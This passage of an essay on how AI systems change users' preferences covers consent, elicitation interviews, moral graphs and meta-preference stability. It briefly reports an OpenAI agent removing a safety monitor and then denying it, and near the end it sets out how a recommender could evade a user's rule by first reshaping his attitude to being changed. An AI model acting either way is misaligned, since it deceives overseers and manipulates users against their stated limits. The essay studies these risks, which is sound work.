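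A person could reasonably reject any of the five. A novelist may think her best work comes from her inner conflicts. A smoker who pays a hypnotist wants a large, quick change that bypasses his judgment. A patient may prefer a somewhat overoptimistic view of her chances, but an AI that must not let factual errors grow might have to correct it as her illness worsened.

Kanwal and Tran present their list as one possible set, based on evidence about how preferences work and on value judgments that they state openly. Their main defence is that designers who admit that an AI changes people need some view about which changes count as improvements. Writing this view into a formula lets others criticise it, which they can't do when it is buried in the design of a product. They add that a system that structures what people see can't be neutral, because it will affect what they come to want. In one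 Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, altering the posts in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts.

This is a good reply to a company that says it merely gives people what they want. The problems with speed and averages are easy to find because Kanwal and Tran wrote their limits down. The reply is weaker against someone who asks why she should live under those limits, because even if somebody has to make a value judgment, it doesn't follow that researchers should make it for everyone.

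A natural compromise is to treat the five limits as defaults that each person can adjust. The smoker could allow a large change in his taste for cigarettes and almost none in his politics. The novelist could switch off the limit on inner coherence. Designers would then have to ask people which changes they accept and add a rule to stop the AI from talking them into looser limits.

Some of this effort would be wasted on simple products. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a tool with brief, limited effects can rely on a much cruder model of its users. Unlike a spelling checker, a chatbot that someone confides in every night for three years probably needs a theory of personal growth.

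### What OpenAI lets users decide

Companies that deploy AI models have to take a position on these questions without an agreed formula. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

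The Spec gives its models, which it now calls GPT, a fairly specific instruction about reflection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The passage warns against both following instructions too literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. GPT may raise such points and help the user think them through, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

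Kanwal and Tran use reflective endorsement to judge a policy by whether the person approves at the end, when the AI has had time to change him. OpenAI instead wants the user to decide before GPT acts. Under this rule, an assistant could not justify showing Bob a run of conspiracy videos by correctly predicting that he would come to love them.

The same rule is less helpful to people who want to bind themselves. Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. As Mowshowitz reads the Spec, GPT should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. So when Alice asks for a burger, GPT would probably remind her of her earlier instruction and order the burger if she insisted. OpenAI has a reason to lean this way, since an assistant that overrules people for their own good is dangerous when it misjudges them, but Alice had asked to be overruled.

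Helping someone reflect is also a form of influence. A person writing an angry email has usually overlooked several things, including how satisfying it will be to have said it, and choosing which of them to mention can affect what she does. If GPT only mentions reasons for restraint, it could make its users more restrained over a few years without taking any decision away from them. The passage Mowshowitz quotes is about individual decisions, so applying it wouldn't by itself reveal a slow change like this. The limit on influence in Constructive Alignment is meant for such changes.

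The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz explains that users have to override some of these rules explicitly, while GPT can set aside weaker guidelines based on what it infers from the context.

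GPT answers questions objectively by default, but a user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports that GPT should not assume a user wants this just because it thinks they would like to hear it. A man who wants help talking himself into vegetarianism can therefore ask for one-sided arguments, while one who has only shown some sympathy for vegetarians should still get a balanced answer. Requiring an explicit request makes it harder for a model to mistake its own influence for the user's wish, although some people who would have welcomed one-sided arguments will never think to ask.

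Other matters are not up to the user. OpenAI writes the Spec, which sets boundaries, and trains its models to respect them. Developers, the businesses that build products on those models, direct their applications within these boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Suppose a music service builds its recommendations on GPT and wants to promote one record label's artists. A listener who objects to acquiring tastes in this way is protected only as far as OpenAI's rules restrain the service.

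OpenAI's own interests have also shaped its rules. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This will often benefit users, since manipulating them is bad for a company's reputation, but it gives OpenAI a reason to limit a model regardless of what any particular user wants.

In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. This is a strong reason to leave decisions to users, but it doesn't make the defaults neutral. Encouraging people by default to reconsider before sending an angry email favours calm preferences over heated ones,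 which not everybody wants. A user who thinks his honest views come out when he is angry can presumably tell GPT to stop, but only if he notices what it is doing.

Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples give models little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email may be one of these, because most people about to send one would be glad of a moment's pause. It would be more useful to know what GPT should do when a woman has asked it to keep her from writing to her ex-husband and now says, calmly and with good reasons, that she has changed her mind.

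Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, and the company admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

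Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says it emphasizes character and virtue more than OpenAI's document, which he sees as a set of principles and rules of action. A model that relies on character has more freedom to treat the smoker and the novelist differently, but its users will find it harder to predict how it will treat them.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often AI undermines users' own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Such measurements are a first step towards the evidence needed for a limit on AI's influence. They aren't enough to support the comparison that Kanwal and Tran propose, because conversation records don't show who a user would have become without Claude.

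## How could an AI find out which changes a person would accept?

For people to set their own limits on how an AI may change them, its designers must learn which changes each person accepts. The methods range from using things people already do to interviewing them at length about their values. More demanding methods can reveal more about a person, but they also give the AI more chances to change the person's answers.

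### Inferring it from behaviour

A recommender has plenty of data on what its users watch, but the same behaviour can fit very different wishes. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) gives the example of someone who spends twelve seconds on a video. They might enjoy it, hate it, or have stopped scrolling because their spouse started talking.

Some behaviour is more informative. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Overall, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Setting a limit is good evidence that someone wants to scroll less, but it doesn't show whether she wants to lose the urge or only to resist it, or whether she would let an app weaken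 the urge for her.

*Behavior Latticing*, a 2026 paper on inferring the motivations behind people's behaviour, points out that earlier attempts to look beyond clicks mostly relied on designers to choose a higher goal, such as empowerment, although the right goal depends on the user. But even an AI that correctly identifies a person's motive may not know which changes that person would accept. It might work out that a man watches cooking videos because he is lonely, and still not know whether he wants help with his loneliness or just more recipes.

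Asking people what they want often gives a different answer from watching what they do. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, they produced one that was higher in quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The researchers had them choose for someone else to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. However, people may choose differently for others than for themselves. A parent might pack fruit for a child but buy crisps for himself. The researchers also excluded four people whose words and behaviour matched, so we can't tell from this study how common the gap is.

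A gap between what people say they want and what they choose also doesn't show that the stated wish is the one to trust. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help, but urgency didn't predict when they wanted it. The paper suggests that people named urgency because saving mental effort sounds less professional, and because stressful, urgent emails are easier to remember. The woman who says she would like to enjoy documentaries may also be giving the answer that sounds best.

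### Showing people what the AI has inferred

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell users which preferences it has inferred and let them disown any that don't fit. Suppose someone watches several musicals from the 1970s because a friend is staying. The recommender could show him the films that led it to infer a taste for musicals, and he could tell it to treat them as an anomaly. This would take him only a moment, and he wouldn't have to describe himself from scratch.

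Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a similar feature, a page where users can see which topics an AI has inferred they are interested in and ask for more or less of each. By June 2026, the controls covered all of the app's main feeds.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, describes the system behind these controls. The researchers asked 393 users to rate 7,261 interests that the system had inferred about them, and the users rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29 percent had been passing interests. If a user removes an interest, the system keeps the correction even when the user's later behaviour suggests they have that interest.

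An accurate description of a man's interests can still include a guilty pleasure, such as celebrity scandals. To learn his meta-preferences, the page would also need a question about whether he is happy to have this interest. A request for less celebrity news might mean that he is bored with it or that he wants to stop craving it.

The system also records how people respond to the recommendations they asked for. Guo and colleagues found that users liked 11.55 percent of the recommendations that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90 percent of their other recommendations. But they spent 10 percent less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. A recommender trained to maximise viewing time could therefore learn to show fewer videos that match people's declared interests. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the matching videos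 may have been less well chosen because the system has little data on someone's taste in a subject they have only just added.

Showing people an inference about them can also change them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim raised in a conservative family, whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives to resist their influence. But the recommender may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. If so, an explanation of the kind Ashton and Franklin propose could have spared her the mistake by showing her that the posts weren't based on anything she had watched.

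### Short questions and their side effects

An AI could ask the woman, "Would you like to enjoy documentaries more?" Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are questions like this, kept short so that they don't change the person who answers. But even a short question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research showing that people often construct their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

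The wording of questions about change would also affect people's answers. "Would you like to broaden your tastes?" and "May we alter what you enjoy?" could both describe six months of recommended documentaries, but more people would probably agree to the first.

Answering a question about preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran report that people often value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Many people have never considered whether they would let an app change their taste in films, so answering for the first time may partly create the preference the question was meant to measure.

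An AI would also have to predict many answers, perhaps by using a language model in place of the person. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether such models accept false reports of their own choices. Each of fifteen models chose between two responses, and the experimenters then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. A control condition used the same wording but named the response the model had actually chosen. Most models usually corrected the error, but six accepted it unusually often, at rates between 4.1 and 33.0 percent. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent when it had stated only a choice, without giving reasons. The models were also more likely to accept a false report when their original preference was weak. A designer who uses a model to stand in for someone should therefore record the person's own reasons and check that the model doesn't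 just agree with whatever the last question implied.

### Asking for consent before a change

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for permission before it changes a user's preferences. If the recommender could predict how an item would affect those preferences, it could describe the effect and ask whether the user was comfortable with it before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's contents before they watch it. Viewers can't tell from a warning about violence how the film will affect them, but the warning helps them avoid films that would upset them.

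The comparison with film classification understates how hard it is to predict a change before asking a person about it. A film contains the same violence whoever watches it, so a classifier can issue one warning for everybody. Under the consent proposal, an AI would have to predict separately how each viewer would change.

Such forecasts would often be wrong, because most items change very few people. Suppose a conspiracy video would convert 1 viewer in 1,000, and a system identifies 90 percent of those viewers but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 people, it would correctly warn 90 and needlessly warn 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of its warnings would be right, so most people would soon learn to dismiss them, including some who needed them.

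It is also unclear how large a change the system should ask about. If recommendations raise the woman's enjoyment of documentaries from 3 out of 10 to 8 over six months, each evening adds about 0.03 points. Asking her every night about so small a change would be pointless. Asking about the whole six months would make more sense, but it requires a much longer forecast. Any forecast also requires records of how similar viewers changed, so the first viewers would have to decide before anyone could tell them what they were agreeing to.

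An easier approach, closer to film classification, would be for the AI to describe what it intends to show and why, and let the person judge the likely effect. For example, it might say, "I'd like to suggest more documentaries, so that you come to enjoy them." This is feasible when an AI is deliberately trying to change someone. It does less to protect people from a recommender that changes them as a side effect of maximising clicks, since nobody has written down an intention for it to disclose. Even if an AI could forecast its effects perfectly, consent wouldn't be a complete safeguard because, as Ashton and Franklin concede, a recommender could first change what its users are willing to consent to.

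### Interviews

A longer conversation lets people work out what they think. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. They randomly assigned each person either to an interview with an AI or to a second attempt on their own, with similar instructions. The interviewer asked what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of post would help or spoil it. Afterwards, 48 percent of those interviewed preferred the new feed to the one based on their original description, 29 percent preferred the original, and 23 percent were neutral. Opinion split almost evenly in the group without an interviewer, so the improvement seems to have come from the interview, not just from a second attempt.

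The interview may have uncovered what people already wanted, or it may have given them new wishes that the feed then satisfied. Popowski and colleagues describe people's first ideas about a feed as vague and unstable. Researchers could test the two explanations by having two interviewers suggest different examples to the same person. If she ended up with two different feeds, the interviewers would have supplied some of her wishes.

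Interviewers can also draw the wrong conclusions. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from a standard survey they had filled in, and the other from an AI's reading of their casual chats with it. Three quarters thought the survey chart represented them better. The AI did worse on values they hadn't discussed with it, yet one participant seemed to accept its explanation of a score on a subject that had never come up.

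### The moral graph

The most ambitious of these interviews asks people about their values instead of their feeds, and then about moving from one value to another. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to learn which values should guide a chatbot's answers to difficult questions. OpenAI funded the first trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes.

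Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A GPT-4 interviewer then asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when answering. People often began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer would then ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by that value, or what someone they admired would pay attention to in such a choice.

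Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, which matter to them as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only allowing an intimate conversation counts as a value. The interviewer summarised each value on a card, which the participant could edit. One card might contain an instruction for the chatbot to look for people with more life experience whom the girl could consult. Ninety-seven percent of participants arrived at a card.

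The next stage compared the cards. Value A is wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what was really important about B or balances B against other things that matter. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* contained 85 values and 100 links.

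To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D's score. As the researchers counted more participants' judgments, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top under PageRank, but slipped slightly when only direct votes were counted.

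Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process. They also showed each participant their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair.

A judgment that someone became wiser resembles a preference-change preference because it evaluates a change and the reason for it, as well as the values at the start and end. An AI that had only a ranking of values would know where people might end up, but not which changes they regard as learning. The judgment and the preference still differ in important ways. Participants judged fictional people, and a woman may admire someone who gave up ambition for family life without wanting to do so herself. The stories also didn't say who or what was behind the change. She might think a friend had grown wiser through bereavement, but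 be appalled if an AI had arranged the same growth through a year of carefully chosen messages.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases could affect the results and that a convincing story might sway people. A skilled writer could make Bob's conversion look like a gain in wisdom too, by saying that he used to trust official accounts until he realised he had always cared about the truth and began checking things for himself. A useful test would be to write equally persuasive stories for the same pair of values in both directions. If participants approved of both, they would be responding to the writing. The graph contained only one small loop, in which each value was judged wiser than the next all the way round. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems,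 because GPT-4 chose which moves to propose.

### From the moral graph to Full-Stack Alignment

The three researchers later joined a much larger group, including Matija Franklin, to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that companies, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, need to serve people's values. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which include some account of what a value is and how values support or improve on one another, and cites the moral graph as an early example. One aim is to distinguish changes of value that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. In one account the paper draws on, a new value is an improvement if the person who holds it judges that it corrects an error or omission in the old one.

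Edelman and colleagues doubt that meta-preferences alone are enough. They argue that using them to repair a preference model brings in ideas about authenticity and flourishing that the model itself can't supply. They add that an interviewer could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and needs some theory of value to know which few are worth asking about. This second objection is a strong practical one, because an AI trying to find out whether someone values integrity has to know to ask about promises that are awkward to keep, and not about ice cream.

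But a theory that tells the AI what to ask can also make it miss changes that people would happily accept. *Full-Stack Alignment* separates values from tastes, and many wishes about change are about tastes. Ashton or Franklin's wish to like mushrooms would probably not get a values card, and neither would the woman's wish to enjoy documentaries unless she connected it to something deeper. An assistant that looked only for values might therefore ignore such wishes.

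Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI is helping someone think about their values or subtly manipulating them. They also warn that in a long conversation, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from what they merely accepted when the AI suggested it. If an assistant asks a man whether he exercises for "vitality and joy", and he says yes, it has learned less about him than if he had used those words first.

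## Are meta-preferences stable?

An AI may know which changes to their values a person accepts, but that knowledge becomes outdated if the person's meta-preferences change. Ashton and Franklin write that meta-preferences can change but are more stable than ordinary preferences, which can shift from moment to moment. In their example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now, but not their wish to be healthy. They allow that a chronic illness could change that wish.

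The example makes the claim look easier to support than it is. A wish to be healthy is an object-level preference, unless it includes a wish to crave different food. The example also compares a lasting goal with a passing appetite, although many object-level preferences last for decades. It would be fairer to test whether a wish to love jazz tends to outlast a love of jazz.

For the claim itself, Ashton and Franklin cite a book by Pettigrew, the philosopher whose test for nudges ParetoUD generalises. But in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues something close to the opposite. He rejects the proposal that people whose values may change should let their second-order preferences decide, because these often change "in lock-step" with first-order ones. A childless person may prefer being childless and approve of that preference. After becoming a parent, the same person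 may prefer parenthood and approve of that just as firmly. Third-order preferences may change too, so consulting them may not help.

Pettigrew's cases are hypothetical, and he gives no figures on how common they are. His argument therefore doesn't show that meta-preferences are usually unstable, and it can't support the claim that they are more stable either.

### What would count as stable?

A person asked how she wants her values to change might give the same answer a week later. She might also give it when she is tired or angry, or when the question is worded differently. Or her answer might stay the same after a major change in her life, such as an illness or the birth of a child.

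Someone's meta-preferences can be stable in one of these ways and not in the others. A gambler may tell every interviewer for ten years that he wants to lose the urge to bet, but not want to lose it whenever he is inside a casino. A woman's meta-preferences may be the same in every mood until she has a baby. An AI assistant that asks people about their meta-preferences only once needs answers they would repeat. To decide whether to obey the gambler while he is in the casino, it needs to know how his answer varies with his state of mind. To plan decades ahead, it needs answers that are unlikely to change after major life events.

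### Wanting a different personality

The most direct evidence comes from psychologists who ask people whether they want to change their personality. They usually ask about the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Wanting to be more extraverted often includes wanting to enjoy company more, so it is close to a preference about a preference.

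Most adults have some goal to change their personality, but researchers rarely ask about it more than once. *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) found that studies measured personality 7.35 times on average, but change goals only 1.58 times. Researchers mostly want to know whether people achieve these goals, so they record the goal at the start and then track the trait.

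*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which people who began by wanting more of a trait tended to report an increase in it. This suggests that many of the goals were more than a passing mood. Longer studies are less encouraging. In *You can't always get what you want*, Lücke, Quintus and colleagues (2021) followed 255 younger and 127 older adults in Germany for two years. People's goals didn't consistently predict how their traits changed, even when they rated the goals as important or feasible. Some participants may have kept a goal and failed to reach it, while others may have dropped it within a month. The researchers asked about some of the goals again later, but didn't use those answers in this analysis.

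Even repeated answers would need careful interpretation, because people tend to want more of the traits on which they score low. Suppose a shy man rates his sociability at 3 out of 7, would like it to be 5, and so says he wants to be more sociable. Two years later he has reached 5 and says he wants no change. His answer has changed even though his ideal is still 5. Another man wants two more points when he is at 3, and two more when he reaches 5. His answer looks stable, but his ideal has moved from 5 to 7. An AI should therefore record the level people want to reach as well as the direction in which they want to change.

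### Asking to be overruled

Some people with severe mental illness write a *self-binding directive*, in which they consent in advance to involuntary hospital admission or treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers. The directive expresses a meta-preference about which of their states of mind should prevail.

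Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding directives were a good idea. The researchers analysed the reasons 565 respondents gave.

| View of self-binding directives | People | Most common reason or concern |
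|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89% of this group) |
| Unsure | 37 (7%) | How to write a directive and carry it out (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | How to write a directive and carry it out (51%) |

Many respondents knew the subject from experience, since 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been detained there. But only about 6 percent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think these directives are a good idea. The low response rate and the wording could both have raised the level of support.

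One participant agreed with such directives when looking back at a past detention, but added that "my views were very different at the time due to my illness". This person's meta-preference may be stable from one period of health to the next and still reverse during each crisis. Such a reversal is why a directive is useful to them, and why an AI can't simply follow their most recent answer. People also disagree about which state of mind to trust. Among those who rejected the directives, 40 percent said that their thinking when unwell was valid.

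This survey measured attitudes and didn't follow people who had signed a directive. Gergel and colleagues found only three earlier surveys on the subject, all very small. They also mention research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified, but that research wasn't about patients who had asked for it in advance. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed patients and professionals with experience of these directives in the Netherlands, where the law has provided for them since 2008. Interviews like these can uncover problems, but measuring stability would require asking the same people when they sign, during a crisis and after they recover.

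Approval after recovery would also be hard to interpret. Pettigrew describes choosing between two novels when he knows he will become so absorbed in either one that he will be glad he picked it. Because he would be glad in both cases, he can't use his future gladness to decide which to read. Similarly, patients might approve afterwards whether doctors followed their directive or let them refuse treatment. Researchers would need to compare both groups and ask patients how well they thought things had gone, as well as whether they approved.

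### Indirect evidence

Other research measures the stability of moral judgments, life goals and personality. These are not meta-preferences, but the results suggest how stable a designer might expect meta-preferences to be.

*Moral Change or Noise?* asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's dependants, past crimes, drinking, and the years of life a transplant would add. The researchers analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

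On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when they found the comparison difficult or took more features into account.

An AI that asked only once about the hardest comparisons would therefore record the answer a person gives less often about one time in five. If the person's answers were independent of each other, asking three times and taking the majority would reduce this to about one in ten. But taking the majority corrects only for noise. If someone permanently changes their mind after the second interview, the majority still reflects the view they have abandoned.

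The researchers also trained AI models to predict people's choices. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent method of deciding were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers had a smaller gap of 5 points but made more errors overall. For the least stable people, the models' predictions tended to become less accurate as time passed after training.

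Much of this instability followed a pattern, but its cause is unclear. Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should probably prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too. Preferences about one's own future tastes could be at least as unstable, since many people have never thought about them, but nobody can infer how often they change from answers about kidneys.

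Studies of life goals cover much longer periods. Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004), in *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, asked 298 students six times in four years how important various goals were to them. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* compared 251 people's goals at about 18 and 40. Both studies found considerable *rank-order stability*, which means that people who cared more than others about a goal tended to go on doing so. Rank order can be stable even if everyone changes. If three friends rate the importance of wealth at 9, 7 and 5, and later at 6, 4 and 2, their rank order is the same although each rating has dropped three points. Among the students, the average importance of most goals did fall. An AI serving one person needs to know how much that person's own goals have changed, which rank-order stability does not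 measure.

Evidence on major life changes is mixed. *Life events and personality change*, a meta-analysis covering 121,187 people, found that events such as a first job, marriage or divorce had reliable but fairly small effects on personality, life satisfaction and self-esteem. A small average effect can still include large changes in a few people. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training leads recruits to value conformity more. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes values as relatively stable but not immutable, and reviews experiments that try to change them.

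None of these studies compares people's meta-preferences with their ordinary preferences over the same period, so Ashton and Franklin's claim remains a plausible guess.

### Approving of something you can't imagine

Even a stable meta-preference may be about a change that the person can't evaluate beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies *transformative experiences*, which can teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and can also change what they value. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. On her account, as Pettigrew explains it, many people can't know what it is like to be a parent until they are one, so they can't know beforehand how much they would value it. This means they can't make the decision in the usual way, by comparing how much they value each outcome.

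This threatens meta-preferences because many of them are about becoming someone new. A man may say for ten years, in every mood, that he wants to be the kind of person who loves being a father. If Paul is right, he has never fully known what he was approving, and an AI that helped him become that person would be acting on a very stable preference for something he couldn't imagine.

Paul suggests that people in the man's position base their decision on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else they care about. He proposes treating their future reaction as another uncertainty, like the weather. In his made-up example, 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. If the man has no reason to think he is unusual, the expected value of becoming a parent is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6, or −0.8. That is slightly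 worse than staying childless if he values that at 0.

Paul replies that someone who chooses like this is alienated from the decision, because it rests on other people's reactions instead of his own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he uses the statistics only as evidence about how he would react. This seems right but incomplete. An AI could supply much better statistics than he could gather from friends, but if fatherhood changes his values, the 10 or the −12 will reflect the values he has then. He still has to decide how much those new values should count now.

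### Letting past and future selves vote

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. For each possible outcome, the present self takes a weighted average of the scores that all the selves would give it. Past selves may earn weight by making sacrifices that benefited the present self. Other selves get more weight if they share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values.

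One of Pettigrew's cases is Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her as she is now. But if she joins, she will probably come to value conformity much more and be very satisfied. Pettigrew suggests these scores for each career, assuming she chooses it.

| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri |
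|---|---|---|---|
| **Police officer** | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| **Conservation officer** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the police force scores about 7.3 and conservation scores 6, so Aneri should join the police. Pettigrew rejects requiring equal weights, partly because it would make it too easy to abandon one's values for others that are easier to satisfy. Equal weights could even favour learning to accept an oppressive society over improving it. He would give less weight to the values Aneri would have as a police officer, since they are far from her present ones. If that weight is 20 percent, the police force scores 5.2 and Aneri should choose conservation. The two careers tie at 25 percent.

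The method gives Aneri a clear way to think about her choice, even if her meta-preferences change along with her values. But she can't use it to determine whether the right weight is 20 percent or 30. It also takes little account of whether she wants to change. One version of Aneri might dread becoming a conformist, while another might think she is too headstrong and hope that joining the police will cure her of it. If both give the two careers the same scores and their values would change equally, the calculation favors the same career for both.

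Pettigrew says his list of reasons for giving a self more weight is probably incomplete, so a designer could add Aneri's meta-preferences to it. If Aneri hopes to become less headstrong, she could then give her future self more than 25 percent of the weight, and if she dreads conformity, she could give that self less. But like Bob, she may see the change differently once it has happened.

### What stability is worth to a designer

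If meta-preferences are stable, an AI could ask about them rarely, which would save people time and give it fewer chances to influence their answers. It could also treat a sudden reversal as a reason to check before acting. If a woman has said for five years that no app may change her politics, and one evening tells her assistant to make her more conservative, the assistant should at least ask her again a week later.

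A meta-preference can be stable without being worth following. A boy whose family taught him to be ashamed of wanting to dance may still be ashamed at seventy. Someone else may want to stop enjoying pop music because he believes it damages the brain, and he will go on wanting this until somebody corrects him. An AI that questioned either of them repeatedly would become more confident about what he wants, but he would still be mistaken.

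The stability of a meta-preference doesn't explain why it should prevail over the preference it conflicts with. Pettigrew compares such conflicts to inconsistent beliefs. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C can become consistent by revising either opinion. Similarly, a man who loves dancing but wishes he didn't could give up the wish instead of the love of dancing. Pettigrew sees no principled reason always to favor the higher-order preference. A designer who favors whichever preference has lasted longer would sometimes favor the man's love of dancing over his wish to lose it.

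Rewarding stability would also count against people who change their minds for good reasons. Consider a woman who wanted for thirty years to be more obedient to her husband and stopped wanting it last month. An assistant that treated her new view as noise because she had held the old one for so much longer would keep helping her to obey him, even though she could explain what had changed if it asked.

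## Can the meta-preferences themselves be corrupted?

An assistant could avoid holding that woman to her old view by always following her latest meta-preferences. But then anyone who can change her meta-preferences, including the assistant, can change what the assistant may do to her. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change its users' meta-preferences to win their consent, but they don't know how easy this would be.

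Such a change is *value corruption*, a change in someone's values that discredits the new values as a guide to what an AI should do for them. Not every change an AI causes is corruption. For example, if a man bans political content and his AI assistant points out that the ban also hides election dates, he has a good reason to relax it.

### Getting round Bob's rule

Suppose Bob, who isn't yet a conspiracy theorist, gives his AI only one rule, that it may not show him anything that would change his political beliefs. The AI checks each action against whatever rule he holds at the time, and otherwise maximises his moment-by-moment scores. It can't show him conspiracy videos, but the rule doesn't cover his attitude to being changed, so the AI can change that attitude first by showing him stories about people who were glad that something overturned their views.

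| Step | What the AI shows | Bob's rule at the time | Bob's score |
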